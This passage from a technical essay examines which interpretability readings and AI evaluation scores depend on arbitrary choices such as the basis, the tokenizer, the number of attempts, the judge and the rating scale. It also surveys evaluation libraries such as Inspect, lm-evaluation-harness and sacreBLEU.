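The results for steering vectors are mixed. Several copies of the bracket model shared fixed input and output weights. One vector had almost the same effect in the other copies, a second needed about four times the dose, and a third had a much larger effect than in the original. In Pythia-70m, where the copies share no weights, McCann tested vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. All three changed predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much in the other models as in the original. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure captures only the size of a change, so it doesn't show that a vector for positive sentiment made the text negative. McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before transferring it, but reports no test of a rotated one.

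A language model's final matrix provides some fixed reference points. It has one direction for each token, so researchers can describe an internal direction by the tokens whose scores it raises. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) compared two models of GPT-2 size trained from different seeds. Their output directions agreed, but the frames they used to represent concepts in earlier layers were about 90 degrees apart. Oskin warns that such angles are easy to over-interpret. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are usually within about four degrees of a right angle, so 90 degrees only means that the frames look unrelated.

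### Are sparse autoencoder features unique?

Two autoencoders can also learn different features from the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed for the autoencoders' initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner in both the encoder, which detects the feature, and the decoder, which adds the feature's direction to the reconstruction.

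Autoencoders from different training runs shared only 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features. Even with nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were clearly interpretable, so a single training run misses some features researchers would want to know about.

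This result comes from variation in the solution that the autoencoder's training reaches, not from a change in the model's basis. The model is the same in both runs, and both autoencoders receive its activations in the same coordinates. The pairing also removes the effect of numbering the features differently.

A shared seed can hide the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably helped other researchers match features between layers. A shared seed might also explain an odd result from McCann, who trained a separate autoencoder on each copy of Pythia-70m and found that the best-matching decoder directions had an average cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers. If the copies' bases differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among a few thousand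 directions should have a cosine below 0.2. Autoencoders that started from identical weights and kept much of their original decoder could produce such matches, but McCann doesn't report how the autoencoders were initialised.

Some of the disagreement between autoencoders is still a choice of basis in a looser sense. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared, comparing only decoder directions and again using a threshold of 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

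The unstable features were rarely the same in two runs, but together they spanned similar subspaces. A simulation shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run could divide the plane differently.

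In this situation, "which features lie in this plane?" has no unique answer, but "how much of the activation lies in this plane?" does. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the simulation doesn't show that every unstable feature arises this way. The subspace in GPT-2 also has many more dimensions than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% of the whole space's dimension.

The unstable features matter less to the model's predictions. Removing four times as many of them, to compensate for how rarely they are active, still did less damage than removing stable ones. Measuring stability also revealed a failure that scoring automatic explanations missed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic explanations of those features could still receive high scores.

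The number of features is a separate choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some of the added features reduced the error, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed information. Others duplicated what it already represented and helped only if they replaced its existing features.

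Larger autoencoders can learn combinations of basic features, so they don't simply approach a complete list of the basic ones. If activations represent three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each pair of colour and shape, so that only one is active for a blue square. Training favours the combinations because it rewards having few active features. Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

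Going from six directions to nine isn't a change of basis, because an invertible matrix keeps the number of directions the same. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Anyone who claims that "the model has a feature for Einstein" therefore has to specify the autoencoder, including its size and seed, even if everybody agrees on the model's coordinates.

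There may be another obstacle to using one list of features for all texts. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) divided the activations of Llama 3.2 3B into clusters of similar contexts, gave each cluster its own basis and estimated how to translate between neighbouring clusters. Translating around a loop of clusters didn't always lead back to the starting point. No choice of local bases could remove this mismatch, because if one made all the translations agree, every loop would close. The size of the mismatch does depend on Javidnia's rule for matching clusters.

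### Training can favour particular axes

The strongest objection to treating the residual stream's coordinates as arbitrary is that a few coordinates in large trained transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. If training chose the basis at random, large features would spread over many coordinates.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic tested whether the native coordinates of a 200-million-parameter model were special. They mainly measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and equals 3 for a bell curve. For example, a vector with 1,000 coordinates and only one nonzero value has a kurtosis of about 1,000. After a random rotation, its coordinates roughly follow a bell curve and its kurtosis is about 3. The model's residual vectors had a kurtosis far above 3 in their native coordinates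 and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the native coordinates were special.

The model's performance did not depend on the extreme values lining up with the basis. Elhage and colleagues first replaced LayerNorm with a form of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. They then rotated the residual stream of the trained model and adjusted the weights to match, which barely affected the quality of its predictions. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3, the value for a normal distribution.

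That left the training algorithm as the most likely cause. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides the update for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). On the first step, Adam divides each coordinate by its own size and moves in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the first lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and Adam moves in the direction (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old axes. The same gradient gives two different steps. Plain gradient descent moves along the gradient, so its direction doesn't depend on the axes.

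Elhage and colleagues didn't consider it proven that Adam causes the privileged basis, but later experiments support that explanation. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the extreme coordinates in a model with 12 million parameters and found no privileged basis when they trained with stochastic gradient descent instead. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before estimating their size, which almost eliminated the extreme values. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained two transformers that started as rotated copies of each other. Under Adam, they stopped being equivalent at the first step.

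An axis could be unusual in one model without meaning anything in another. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models favour similar axes. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of another using one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference is small, but the native axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they could find scored far higher than the native axes.

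In five sizes of Pythia, this advantage of the native axes was close to zero before training and grew to about 0.014 by the end, so it is mostly a product of training. The architecture gives no reason to expect it, since *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks in an idealised class can be equivalent without sharing any residual coordinate. De Varda and colleagues' result is also compatible with the nearly random rotations between the Pythia-70m models, because tests of the whole rotation could easily miss such a slight preference.

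The objection is right about trained models, but their coordinates still aren't invariant. "Coordinate 17 is large on French text" can be a reliable fact about a particular checkpoint, and it may help explain how Adam shaped that checkpoint, but it isn't a fact about the function the model computes. The studies of privileged bases are informative because they specify the basis and compare it with random rotations. If a reading stays the same after such a rotation, it doesn't depend on the native axes.

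### What common readings depend on

Invariance doesn't guarantee that a reading measures importance. In McCann's bracket model, two attention heads had weights about as large as those of essential heads. But ablating these two, by replacing their output with its average, had almost no effect on the model's errors.

Whether a change of basis affects a linear probe's accuracy depends on how researchers fit the probe. If they refit it in the new basis without penalizing its weights, it can make the same predictions as before. If they penalize squared weights, stretching a coordinate by a factor of 10 lets the probe use a weight one tenth as large for the same effect, which reduces the penalty on that weight to one hundredth, so the fitted probe and its accuracy may change.

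The table below assumes that the architecture stays the same.

| Reading | Dependence on the basis | Other choices to name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of an MLP neuron | none for ratios between inputs; comparisons between neurons depend on their scaling | texts |
| Value of a residual coordinate | complete | checkpoint, texts |
| Norm of a residual vector | only on the overall scale; ratios of norms are invariant | layer, texts |
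| Cosine between activations | none in the residual stream; strong for an attention head's values | dataset, if the cosine is weighted by covariance |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | none if researchers refit it without a penalty | labelled data, any penalty |
| Effect of an ablation | none for a whole head or layer; complete for one residual coordinate | replacement value, texts, measure of the effect |

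## Which evaluation scores depend on an arbitrary choice?

Evaluation scores come from a network's outputs, so they depend on how evaluators count, compare and average those outputs, but not on the network's internal basis. Some of these choices affect only how a result is written, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a formula converts one score into the other. Others change what the evaluator measures, so nobody can calculate the score under one choice from the score under another.

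### Tokenizers and perplexity

A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. If that probability is *p*, a compression program that uses the model needs about −log₂ *p* bits to store the token. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) adds up these numbers to get the size of the compressed text, which is smaller when the model predicts better.

Developers usually report an average instead. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity. The average depends on the tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens.

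Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 700 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) The first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, and the second's splits it into 200.

| | 250 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 2.8 nats | 3.5 nats |
| Perplexity | 16 | 33 |
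| Bits per byte | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The perplexities make one model look twice as good, although both would compress the text to the same size. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total by the length of the text, which is the same for every tokenizer:

700 / (ln 2 × 1,000) = 1.01.

A score in bits per byte also depends on how the text is encoded. UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores an English letter in one byte and a Russian letter in two. Bits per byte is therefore suitable for comparing two models on the same text, but not for comparing one model's skill in English and Russian.

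The choice of unit affects a current safety proposal. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) summarises the plan from the point of view of Anthropic, a competitor, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

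OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a much later model about 0.76 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure as the average negative natural logarithm for each token, which would make the unit nats per token. But OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this.

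Even a small uncorrected difference would matter. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 (0.91/0.95) instead of 0.91, and this apparent setback of 0.05 would hide real progress. One of the blog's main observations is that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. With 5% fewer tokens, equal scores would mean that the later model needs 5% fewer bits for the same code.

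Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the same data for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, so their results also use OpenAI's unit. They find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If all 13 models had the same tokenizer, this ratio would be the same in nats per token and in bits per byte, because the conversion multiplies both slopes by the same factor. The switch to GPT-4o's tokenizer can't have caused the faster fall that began in 2026, but it could have made the earlier slope too flat, in which case the true acceleration would be less than sevenfold. Using the logarithm is also a choice, but it has little effect here, since the ratio would be about 6.5 for perplexity itself.

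Comparisons between laboratories are much less reliable. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, so suppose regulators set a limit of 0.70. A laboratory whose tokens average 4 bytes reaches it at 0.175 nats per byte. Another laboratory has an equally good model, but its tokens average 4.5 bytes, so its model scores 0.79 per token and appears well short of the limit. A laboratory could even move away from the limit by changing its tokenizer. Unless the limit specifies a text and a unit, "log-perplexity below 0.70" is as incomplete as "the sun's mass is greater than 10⁶".

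Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan warned that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, since each company uses its own data and units. Even the shapes are comparable only if each company kept the same tokenizer or corrected for any change, because changing tokenizers puts a step in the curve.

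The repaired question is how many bits per byte each model needs to encode a named text that none of them has seen. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* comes close to this for 19 open-weight models, using text from after every model's training cutoff and log-perplexity normalised to be independent of the tokenizer. The choice of text could still have affected the results. Toby Ord has objected that OpenAI's measure, which uses private code, may make recent models look better than they are, because developers now train them more on code. Ivanov's main result was about the same on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. This suggests that the choice of text matters little for open models, but doesn't show that the same is true of OpenAI's private code.

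### Attempts and judges

An attacker who has a 5% chance of getting prohibited output at each attempt has a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. An evaluator could report either 5% or 64% as the attack success rate.

Unlike the tokenizer's effect, this difference has no general conversion formula. The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same 5% chance of working on each attempt. If instead 5% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, the rate is still 5% after 20 attempts. The number of attempts can also change which system looks safer. Suppose that every prompt has a 5% chance per attempt against system X, and that 10% of the prompts always work against system Y and the rest never do. X looks safer with one attempt per prompt (5% against 10%), but Y looks safer with 20 (10% against 64%).

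In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. They set two conditions for comparing two rates. First, the underlying quantities must be conceptually comparable, which requires a shared idea of what counts as success and how to combine repeated attempts. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity, which depends on the prompts and on the judge that labels the outputs.

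One of their examples is an attack that exploits the settings a model uses to choose its next token. Its inventors, Huang and colleagues, tried 49 combinations of settings on each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any output was harmful. They then compared their success rate with that of a rival method that made far fewer attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 49 independent attempts will succeed 92% of the time, even if the settings make no difference. A fair test of the settings would also give the rival method 49 attempts.

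Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the judge may make more mistakes on one system's style of answer. Suppose that it catches 90% of harmful outputs from both systems but also flags 2% of X's harmless outputs and 10% of Y's, perhaps because Y discusses the dangerous topic at length while refusing. If X truly produces harmful output 25% of the time and Y 20%, the measured rates are

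- X: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.24
- Y: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.26

so the judge reverses the order. A tool that records the judge's name would accept this comparison. To detect the problem, it would need error rates for each system, which evaluators can estimate by having people label a sample of the outputs.

"Which system is safer against this attack?" has a definite answer once evaluators specify the set of prompts, the number of attempts, the rule for combining the results and the standard for harmful output. They can also plot the attack's success rate against the number of attempts. If one system's curve is lower throughout, the comparison doesn't depend on how many attempts they choose.

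### The reference model

Benchmarks often have different units or ranges, so evaluators sometimes divide each score by a reference model's score before averaging. Suppose model A scores 2 and 8 on two benchmarks and model B scores 4 and 5, where higher scores are better.

| Reference | A's ratios | A's average | B's ratios | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 0.625 | 1.31 |
| B | 0.5, 1.6 | 1.05 | 1, 1 | 1 |

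B is 31% ahead when A is the reference, but A is 5% ahead when B is the reference. The choice of reference changes the ranking because dividing by the reference's low score on a benchmark gives that benchmark more weight.

Philip Fleming and John Wallace described this error in computer engineering in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). They compared the running times of three processors on five programs. With processor R as the reference, R had the lowest average time. With processor M as the reference, R had the highest average and appeared 32% slower than M. They recommended the geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the product of the scores. It is 4 for A and 4.47 for B. B is 12% ahead whichever model is the reference, because dividing both models' scores by the reference model's scores divides both geometric means by the same factor.

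This protection requires scores that have a meaningful zero and are all positive, because a single score of zero makes the whole mean zero. The geometric mean also treats equal proportional gains as equally valuable, so going from 1% to 2% on a hard benchmark makes up for falling from 80% to 40% on an easy one. James Smith objected in 1988 that the geometric mean doesn't track total running time. If the scores of A and B were times in seconds, A would have the better geometric mean, but B would finish both programs in 9 seconds and A in 10.

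When benchmarks measure accuracy, the ranking of models by geometric mean also depends on an arbitrary choice between counting right answers and counting wrong ones. Suppose one model answers 50% of the questions correctly on one benchmark and 98% on another, while a second model answers 60% and 95% correctly. The geometric means of their accuracies are 70% and 75%, so the second model ranks higher. Their error rates are 50% and 2% for the first model, and 40% and 5% for the second. The geometric means of these error rates are 10% and 14%, so the first model ranks higher.

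A weighted arithmetic mean of the original scores needs no reference model, but someone has to choose the weights. An evaluator who expects users to bring nine easy tasks for every hard one can weight the benchmarks accordingly, and the mean is then the expected share of tasks solved. If the evaluator has no such basis for choosing the weights, a table of the separate scores is more informative than any average.

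### Zero points and latent scales

Chess players have Elo ratings, and some AI leaderboards use similar ratings to rank models from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual formula predicts that a player who is *d* points ahead wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A gap of 200 points between two Elo ratings predicts that the higher-rated model will win 76% of the time. Ratings of 1,200 and 1,000 predict the same result as 2,200 and 2,000, because only the gap enters the formula. The ratio of the ratings is 1.2 for the first pair and 1.1 for the second, so it makes no sense to call a model "20% better" based on its rating. The ratio depends on where the scale's zero is set, as it does for temperatures in Celsius. To repair the question, an evaluator could ask for the odds of winning, which are 3.16 to 1 for both pairs.

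Researchers estimate latent (hidden) abilities in much the same way. In the simplest version, the probability that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single latent score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.63, GPT-5 exactly 150.00 and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.55. GPT-5.4 Pro's score is 9.6% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it would be 31% higher if Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score.

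Comparisons of differences are safer because they don't depend on where the zero is or how large a point is. For example, the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro is 1.6 times the gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5. Epoch AI makes this kind of comparison when it reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. Ivanov's main result is also a ratio of slopes. At a fixed log-perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3 points a year at the frontier of open models.

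These statements still assume that a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale, which the data alone don't establish. Suppose a model's ability rises from 0 to 1 to 2 over two years. Another researcher could replace every ability and difficulty with its exponential and rewrite the formula so that all the predictions stay the same. The abilities would then be 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the steady progress would appear to accelerate.

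In the original units, equal steps multiply the odds of solving any given task by equal factors. The question "Did those odds grow by a larger factor this year than last year?" therefore has an answer on both scales, but "Did ability grow faster?" has no answer until someone names the scale. Perrier suggests "is at least as capable as" as an example of a relation between AI systems that numbers could represent. If the numbers represented only that order, they would form an ordinal scale, and nobody could compare gains.

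A model's latent score can also change while the model stays the same. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.06 in one dataset and 153.99 in another. The difference is well within the margins of error, but such scores depend on which models and benchmarks are included, so anyone who quotes one should record the version. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises scales derived from a population of models, because AI changes too quickly to provide a stable reference point.

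Romero and colleagues use the world's human population as the reference instead. They set the difficulty of a question at

*L* = −log_B(*p*),

where *p* is the share of all people who would answer it correctly. With *B* = 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. They regard these levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. Changing *B* does multiply every level by the same factor. But the zero depends on the formula and the population. They attribute a slightly different rule to an earlier framework, log_B(√B/*p*), which adds half a level to everything. Questions with success rates of 10% and 0.1% then move from levels 1 and 3 to 1.5 and 3.5, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2.3.

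Changing the population doesn't shift all the levels equally. If 10% of a group of students can answer one question and 1% can answer another, the levels are 1 and 2. If 1% and 0.5% of people worldwide can answer them, the levels are 2 and 2.3. No test has measured those worldwide shares, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate them from smaller groups' results and descriptions of the participants. Their levels have a clearer meaning than a position among this year's models, but a tool should state the population and estimation method with each level.

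### One benchmark, two setups

Suppose model P scores 100% on a reasoning benchmark with a test setup adapted to its developer's models, but 70% with the standard setup. Model Q, from another developer, scores 79% with the standard setup, and nobody has adapted a setup for it.

P would lead Q by 21 points in a table of each model's best result but trail by 9 in a table restricted to the standard setup. P's two scores don't contradict each other, because they come from different procedures.

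The better setup depends on the purpose. A safety assessor who wants to know what P can do with good support should use the adapted setup, since the standard one would understate the danger. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, although it may still suit one developer's models more than another's. Comparing the models at their best would require an equally careful adaptation for Q. The question "Which model is better at this benchmark?" is ill-posed until the asker specifies which of these comparisons they mean.

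### Ratings from one to five

Evaluators often ask a language model to rate answers from 1 to 5, then average the ratings. The order of the grades has a meaning, but the distance between them may not. Suppose one model's answers receive 4 and 4, and a second model's receive 2 and 5. The averages are 4 and 3.5. If the evaluator had numbered the same grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, the averages would be 4 and 4.5, and the second model would rank higher.

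*G-Eval* (2023), by Yang Liu and colleagues, depends on the spacing between ratings even when scoring a single answer. To make finer distinctions, their method averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. An answer to which the judge assigns a 50% chance of a 3 and a 50% chance of a 5 scores 4, the same as an answer with a 100% chance of a 4. With the other numbering, the first answer would score 5 and the second would still score 4.

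The average isn't always arbitrary, however. Let the grades have the numbers *c*₁ < *c*₂ < … < *c*₅, and let *G*ₖ be the share of answers rated *k* or higher. The average is then

*c*₁ + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)*G*₂ + (*c*₃ − *c*₂)*G*₃ + (*c*₄ − *c*₃)*G*₄ + (*c*₅ − *c*₄)*G*₅.

Every gap between neighbouring numbers is positive. So if one model has at least as large a share as another at all four thresholds, and a larger share at one or more, it has the higher average under every numbering that keeps the order. If each model leads at some threshold, an evaluator can give either one the higher average by widening the gap at a threshold where it leads enough. In the example, the first model leads at 3 and 4, and the second leads at 5.

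A tool could accept the claim "this model's average rating is higher" when that model leads at all four thresholds. Otherwise, it could report the share of answers rated 4 or higher, or ask the user to state how much each grade is worth. For example, if an evaluator knows that a 5 saves an editor 20 minutes and a 4 saves 10, averaging the minutes saved makes sense.

### Do scale types forbid useful statistics?

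Stevens's lists of permissible statistics would have ruled out averaging ordinal ratings, even where no order-preserving renumbering could change which average is higher. Statisticians objected. Frederic Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953) tells the story of a professor who sells shirt numbers from a vending machine. First-year students complain that the machine gave them low numbers. A statistician compares their average with that of the machine's whole stock and finds that a random draw would almost never produce such a low average. The professor protests that football numbers are only labels and can't be averaged. The statistician replies that numbers behave the same way wherever they came from.

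The statistician is right, and this is consistent with the invariance criterion. The statistician concluded that the machine didn't draw the students' numbers at random from its stock. Renumbering every shirt, sold or unsold, can't change whether this is true, because it concerns how the machine chose the shirts. The average is only evidence for it. The same test might miss the problem after renumbering, but that would make the test weak, not the conclusion meaningless. By contrast, the claim "First-year students are worse players, because their average number is lower" depends on how the shirts are numbered.

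Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993) argues against the idea that data have a fixed scale type. It describes a reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and where two of them drew three valid inferences from the winning number, 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket to see whether she had won, which treats the number as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, who held ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order.

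This argument is strong against a tool that assigns one scale type to a column of data and then bans certain operations on it, but much weaker against Suppes and Zinnes's criterion, which applies to whole statements. A tool must therefore attach the admissible transformations to the claim the user wants to make, not to the column of data. Suppose the average of a judge's ratings, with the usual numbering, predicts which model customers will keep using. That prediction is true or false however anyone else numbers the grades, so an evaluator may use the average for that purpose.

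Velleman and Wilkinson also point out that analysts often find a suitable scale only by exploring the data, for example by trying a logarithm and seeing whether it straightens a curve. A tool that required a scale type before calculating or plotting anything would hinder this exploration.

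## What do current evaluation and interpretability libraries check?

Current libraries are too permissive to hinder exploration. Evaluation frameworks record many of the settings behind a score but return it as a plain number that users can compare with any other. Interpretability libraries may change a model's internal coordinates without marking the activations they store. The few checks that stop a calculation come mostly from statistics and physics software.

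### Evaluation frameworks

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. In its 2025 versions, the log of each run records the model, the dataset, the number of attempts at each task and the rule that combines their scores. The default rule takes the mean and another takes the highest score, so one success in five attempts scores 0.2 under the default and 1 under the other.

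If the user doesn't choose a judge for model-graded answers, the model under evaluation grades its own answers. Two models evaluated with the same settings can therefore have different judges.

A score in Inspect's log has a name and a value, but no unit or scale type. To calculate accuracy, Inspect counts a correct answer as 1, a partly correct one as 0.5 and an incorrect one as 0. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, while model B gets 30 right, 50 partly right and 20 wrong. B's accuracy is 0.55 and A's is 0.50. If a partly correct answer counted as 0.3, B's accuracy would be 0.45, below A's. Users can change the 0.5, but Inspect doesn't require a justification for the value used.

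EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the lm-evaluation-harness. Since version 0.4 (December 2023), its results table has listed the task's version, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the metric and the standard error. For multiple-choice questions, the metric's name can identify how the model's answer was chosen. `acc` picks the answer with the highest log-probability, while `acc_norm` first divides each log-probability by the answer's length in bytes. If a 10-byte answer has a log-probability of −6 and a 20-byte answer has −8, `acc` picks the first and `acc_norm` picks the second, which has the higher log-probability per byte (−0.4 against −0.6).

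For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the harness avoids the tokenizer problem by reporting perplexity per word, perplexity per byte, and bits per byte, none of which depends on how many tokens a model uses. The harness doesn't stop anyone from subtracting scores from different task versions.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software & Data* describes `torch_measure`, a library for estimating latent abilities. The description is undated, gives no version number and mentions no check on units, scale types, attempts or judges. In the Rasch model, the simplest it lists, only the scale's zero is arbitrary. The two-parameter model multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a discrimination value for each question, so the size of a unit is arbitrary too. For example, an ability of 2, a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1 give the same prediction as an ability of 4, a difficulty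 of 2 and a discrimination of 0.5.

### What a metric's definition leaves open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an online catalogue of AI metrics and measurement methods. Each entry gives a name, a short definition, the relevant characteristics of trustworthy AI, the stages of a system's life at which the metric is useful, its main application and references. Some also list tools. None of the entries from A to D has a separate field for a unit, scale type, number of attempts or judge.

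The catalogue separates two meanings of "attack success rate". The privacy entry defines it as the fraction of test instances for which an adversary correctly links a person's identity or sensitive attributes to a model or dataset. The security entry defines it as the percentage of adversarial inputs that a system misclassifies. Neither is the share of prompts that make a language model produce prohibited output. The entry for "compliance rate", the percentage of prompts that a model complies with, is closer, but it doesn't specify who decides what counts as compliance or how many attempts each prompt gets.

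Another entry defines "average input change amount" as the mean modification across a set of adversarial inputs, but doesn't specify how to measure a modification. Suppose one attack changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each and another changes a single pixel by 0.5. The first modification is larger if we measure the length of the vector of changes (1.0 against 0.5), but smaller if we measure the largest change to any pixel (0.1 against 0.5).

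Anyone can propose an entry by submitting a structured text file for public review, so the catalogue could become a register of counting rules if NIST added fields for them. For now, it helps people find metrics, but a listing is explicitly not an endorsement or a judgment of suitability.

### A signature for translation scores

Machine translation researchers faced a similar problem with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The score depends on how a program splits the reference into words and whether it ignores capitalization. Matt Post's *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mainly because researchers processed the reference differently.

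Post's program, sacreBLEU, does this processing itself and prints a signature with the score, for example:

`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`

This signature lists the choices the score depends on: one reference translation, unchanged capitalization, a word-splitting rule called 13a, a smoothing method and the program's version. The program also warns users if the text already seems to be split into words, but it still prints a score.

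The signature lets readers see whether two scores are comparable. Reports of attack success rates could include a similar line listing the prompt set, the number of attempts and the judge. Software could then compare these lines before subtracting one rate from another.

### Checks that stop a calculation

Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python, warns users when a metric has no defined value. For example, precision is the share of flagged items that belong to a category, so it is 0/0 if a safety monitor flags nothing. By default, scikit-learn returns 0 and warns that precision is "ill-defined", but users can have it return 1 or "not a number" instead. When precision is averaged over ten categories, counting one undefined category as 1 rather than 0 raises the average by 0.1.

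R and pandas, two common data analysis tools, are stricter about ordered categories. If a column contains the grades "poor", "fair" and "good" as an ordered category, taking the mean returns a missing value with a warning in R and raises an error in pandas. Both tools still allow operations that need only the order, such as finding the lowest and highest grades in pandas or a middle grade in R.

These checks work only if the ratings are declared as categories. If a judge's ratings arrive as the numbers 1 to 5, both tools average them without warning. A user can also convert the categories to integers in one step, which works as a cast, but the resulting average doesn't record the conversion. But the rule is stricter than the invariance criterion, because it disallows the mean even when one model leads at every threshold.

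Tea, a statistical language by Eunice Jun and colleagues (2019), uses scale types more directly. The user declares each variable as nominal, ordinal, interval or ratio, describes the study and states a hypothesis. Tea checks properties of the data, such as whether the values follow a bell curve, and uses a constraint solver to find statistical tests whose assumptions hold. For two groups with clearly skewed measurements, it can rule out a t-test, which compares means, and select a test based on ranks.

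Tea comes close to the proposed tool because a declared scale type determines which calculations it will run. But it attaches the type to a variable, so Velleman and Wilkinson's objection applies. It also checks whether a test suits the data, not whether a conclusion would still hold if the scale changed.

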